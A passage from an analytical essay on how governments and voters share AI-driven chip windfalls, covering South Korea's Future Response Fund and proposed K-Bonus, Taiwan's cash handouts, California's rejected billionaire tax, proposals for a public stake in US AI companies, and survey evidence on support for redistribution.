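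Jung reports mostly practical objections. Critics say that "excess" profit is hard to define, and that singling out chipmakers could be an overreach because other industries, such as oil refining, have had windfalls too. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, says current law does not let a third party decide what a firm pays its workers. The main employers' federation has told its members that profit distribution should not be subject to collective bargaining, while a leading union federation wants to bargain over it on behalf of subcontracted workers too. Another academic, Ahn Jong-ki, would instead have the government give preference in contracts and tax breaks to firms that raise subcontractors' pay, but none of these ideas is law.

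### The Future Response Fund

The South Korean government's main response is a new public fund, which the National Assembly approved with the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). That is about $152 billion, or $2,900 per resident.

A formula determines most of the fund's income. The budget ministry calculates what tax revenue would have been if it had grown at its average rate over the past ten years, and anything above that goes to the fund. If revenue was 100 last year and has grown by an average of 5% a year, revenue of 130 this year would put 25 into the fund. A long boom would raise the ten-year average, so less of the boom revenue would go to the fund over time.

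The fund will help young people find jobs, buy homes and start families, and it will invest in AI, education and regional development (Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026)). The government can also draw on it when tax revenue falls short. The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the money to repay government debt instead. Under a compromise, the government may change up to 20% of the fund's planned spending without asking parliament, down from the 30% it had proposed, and may use surplus money to buy back bonds (The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026)). Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, had warned that such a fund could scatter public money and leave policymakers too much discretion.

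South Korea's history would have led a forecaster to expect industrial investment. The speed was harder to foresee, since the law came only five months after the first announcement, which Yi (2026) covered in *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*. The fund is also much less focused on saving than Norway's. It plans to spend about 39 trillion won in 2027, nearly a fifth of its starting money.

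### A cash payment for every South Korean?

Households have gained little from the boom. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that average household income in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.8% higher than a year earlier, but 2.1% lower after inflation. Retail sales fell by 4.2% in October, the sharpest monthly drop since 2020, and youth employment had been declining for 49 months in a row. These figures cover a short period, but they show that the average household's purchasing power can fall even while the state collects nearly a quarter of an enormous profit. A forecast of the public's share therefore shouldn't be treated as a forecast of living standards.

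Kim Min-seok, who chairs the ruling Democratic Party, responded by proposing a national dividend, which he called a "K-Bonus", funded by the excess tax revenue. The president's policy chief had suggested something similar in May. President Lee Jae Myung later called a form of basic income "one of the very useful policy options".

Some analysts think the government could use its discretion over a fifth of the fund's spending to pay everyone about 150,000 won, or $115. The average bonus at SK hynix would be more than 4,000 times as large. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says the government couldn't make even this payment without a supplementary budget, because its discretion applies only to the fund's existing programmes.

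The People Power Party calls the K-Bonus an attempt to buy votes and a bill for future generations. It also argues that extra cash would work against the central bank, which has raised interest rates three times since July to contain inflation. The inflation argument seems weak for a payment that would be a small fraction of 1% of GDP, but it would apply to a dividend large enough to change how people live. In early December the K-Bonus was still a proposal, although the government would know how to deliver it because it had issued one-off consumption coupons in 2025.

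### Taiwan's cash payments

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely at TSMC. The government owns about 6% of the company. Taiwan taxes lightly and has little public debt, so a forecaster might have expected a cautious government to save any windfall. But it had one precedent for sharing, a 2023 payment of NT$6,000 to everyone from the previous year's tax surplus, which cost NT$141.7 billion (Taipei Times (2023)).

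Taiwan's cabinet behaved as the forecaster would have expected, but it didn't make the final decision. Tax revenue in 2024 exceeded the budget forecast by NT$528.3 billion (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet preferred to repay debt, build reserves or spend more on defence. The opposition Kuomintang, the largest party in the legislature, wanted to give everyone NT$10,000, or about $330. In July 2025 legislators added NT$230 billion for these payments to a bill meant to help industries hit by American tariffs. The premier objected that most of the surplus was already committed and that the government would have to borrow NT$101.4 billion.

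Taiwan's government made the payments anyway, and its digital ministry, MODA, says its experience from 2023 made them quicker to deliver. Recipients included citizens, permanent residents and the foreign spouses of citizens, but not the hundreds of thousands of migrant workers on temporary permits.

By August 2026 the government had changed its mind about handouts. President Lai Ching-te proposed another NT$10,000 per person for 2027, which would cost NT$235.7 billion, and said demand for AI had driven the growth that made it possible (Khaosod English's *Taiwan president proposes NT$10,000 cash handout* (2026)). Official forecasters expected the economy to grow by 11.05% in 2026. The Kuomintang called the proposal a reversal and demanded twice as much, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT urges Lai to double planned cash handout to NT$20,000* (2026). The payment needs the legislature's approval.

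Chip revenue paid for some of the 2025 handout, but nobody can say how much, because the surplus came from all of Taiwan's taxes and the premier expected to borrow part of the money. The 2027 payment has a clearer link to AI. Growth of 11% adds about NT$3 trillion to Taiwan's GDP, so the one-time payment would equal roughly 8% of that increase.

BIEN's *Taiwan is considering more universal cash* (2026), from a network that promotes basic income, argues that governments will adopt basic income by handing out cash in a crisis and repeating it until people expect it. Two completed payments are weak evidence for this claim, but Taiwan shows how quickly cash payments can become a habit when parties compete closely and a payment system already exists. South Korea had a similar windfall and put most of it into a fund. A forecaster could not have predicted from the levels of social spending in Taiwan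 and South Korea which would pay cash first.

### California votes on its billionaires

California has long combined high taxes on income with lower taxes on what people own. Its top income-tax rate of 13.3% is the highest of any American state, but Proposition 13, which voters approved in 1978, still limits property taxes. The high income tax and voters' heavy lean towards the Democrats would have suggested that they would approve a tax on billionaires, but Proposition 13 made that less certain.

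In November 2026 California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The margin was 52.8% to 47.2% as of the 9 November count (Hwang, 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to make up for federal cuts to health care. Voters narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure could remove that ban.

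The same voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. Voters in these states seem much more willing to tax large incomes than large fortunes.

Campaign spending may also explain the difference. Billionaires spent $378 million against Proposition 40, more than ten times what its supporters spent. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave over $100 million. The billionaires' total was less than 0.4% of the tax at stake, so it was a good investment if it worked. Their spending resembles the model in Acemoglu's slides, in which a few people with a lot to lose spend heavily to offset the majority's votes.

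The spending may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax, as did several of the Democrats' usual allies, including the state's largest teachers' union. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and Brin and his Google co-founder, Larry Page, had begun cutting ties with the state before the vote (ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026)). A voter could reasonably have wanted billionaires to pay more tax but doubted that one state should try it alone.

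Proposition 40 would have taxed some AI fortunes, although it was not specifically a tax on AI. Anthropic went public 16 days after the vote, and a Californian founder with $20 billion could have owed about $1 billion. The tax that voters extended will apply to more people at AI companies. It adds one to three percentage points to the state's income tax, which covers stock pay and profits from selling shares. If half of the $270 billion in stock pay held by Anthropic's employees were taxable in California at 12%, the state would collect about $16 billion over several years.

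### Proposals for a public stake in American AI

The federal government taxes profits and gains from share sales, and it has rarely owned parts of companies outside emergencies. A forecaster relying on that record would expect AI's owners to keep most of their gains and the Treasury to collect some of the rest later under current law. Politicians and AI companies have proposed going much further, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026.

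Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half their shares to a public fund. The president would appoint its seven board members, subject to Senate confirmation. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, and Sanders estimates that the first payment would be about $1,000 a person. But the bill does not let the fund sell shares, so the money would have to come from companies' dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies aren't profitable (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)). If technology shares yield about a tenth of the 5%, as Cameron argues, residents would get closer to $100. When Sanders released the text in June, the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

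President Donald Trump has been surprisingly receptive to a public stake in AI companies. In June he described ideas in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" and promised that the public would become very rich. He didn't say how large the stakes would be or who would pay for them. His administration has already taken holdings in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing companies (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). A forecast based on American tradition would have missed those holdings. They show that a president can make the state a shareholder without a new law on sharing wealth, but they don't pay residents a dividend.

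The AI companies' proposals leave open how much would be shared. OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and mentioned capital accounts for everyone as an alternative. These statements make it easier for politicians to act, but they don't oblige either company to give up anything.

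Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public fund to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. A government that relied on AI shares to pay for a popular dividend would have a reason to keep share prices high. Sanders instead wants a board that can stop companies from making decisions that would eliminate many jobs. A public half stake could serve either purpose, depending on who appointed the board.

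| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Future Response Fund | Law | 201.5 trillion won | $2,900, mostly for investment and services |
| South Korea's K-Bonus | Proposal | About 7.8 trillion won | $115 |
| Taiwan's 2025 payment | Paid | About NT$230 billion | $330 |
| Taiwan's 2027 payment | Proposal | NT$235.7 billion | $314 |
| California's billionaire tax | Rejected | $100 billion | $2,500, mostly for health care |
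| Sanders's AI fund | Bill | About $350 billion a year | $1,000 a year, if the money is there |

### Polls and ballots

In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% favoured Sanders's idea of moving half of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Yet in California, which is more Democratic than the country overall, only 47% voted for a much smaller levy on billionaires.

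The two questions differed, since people may be more willing to take shares from a company than from a person. But survey respondents also haven't seen months of advertising about what could go wrong, and many of them don't vote. In an Associated Press poll of California's voters, most of those under 30 supported Proposition 40, while about 70% of those aged 65 and over opposed it. Older people vote at much higher rates. A public stake in AI companies would therefore probably do considerably worse in a vote than in a poll, at least if the companies' owners fight it.

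Support for redistribution might grow if more people feared losing their jobs to AI, but the evidence is mixed. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019) found in surveys from European countries that workers in jobs at greater risk of automation were more in favour of redistribution. But those workers may differ from others in ways that surveys don't measure. In experiments by Baobao Zhang (2019), American workers who read about the threat from automation became more convinced that it endangered American jobs, but their views on welfare policy did not change.

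*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the most recent large survey, suggests that fear of AI may turn into anger at the political system. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay were the most supportive of redistribution. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged".

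Jacobs also found that a fifth of workers would keep their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their pay. Money alone would not fully compensate such people, which may help explain why voters hit by earlier automation often turned to right-wing populists rather than parties that promised higher benefits. The survey can't show what causes what, because pessimistic people may both distrust politicians and expect AI to take their jobs. It also measures fear of job losses that mostly haven't happened, and people's views could change if they did.

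### Windfalls from firms that still need workers

Both the continuity view and the break view predict most of these events. Samsung's employees won their bonuses because a strike would have cost the company a lot of money, and politicians in Seoul and Taipei offered cash to people who vote and mostly live on wages. Because such events are about equally likely under either view, they should hardly change anyone's mind about which is right.

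The cases are also few and not fully independent. California shares its federal tax law and many of its billionaires' companies with the rest of the United States. Taiwanese and South Korean politicians watch each other closely, and a Kuomintang legislator who wanted another handout cited the help South Korea gave households with oil prices. Chip profits may also be too short-lived to test whether the sharing lasts. The slump that cut South Korea's corporate tax revenue by 40% came two years after a record.

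The Samsung agreement could eventually provide a better test, because it runs until 2035. It gives chip workers a fixed percentage of profit, however many of them there are. If AI let Samsung earn the same profit with half as many of them, the average bonus for those who remained would double, so they would have less reason to defend their colleagues' jobs. Everyone else's share would depend on how the government used the tax revenue.
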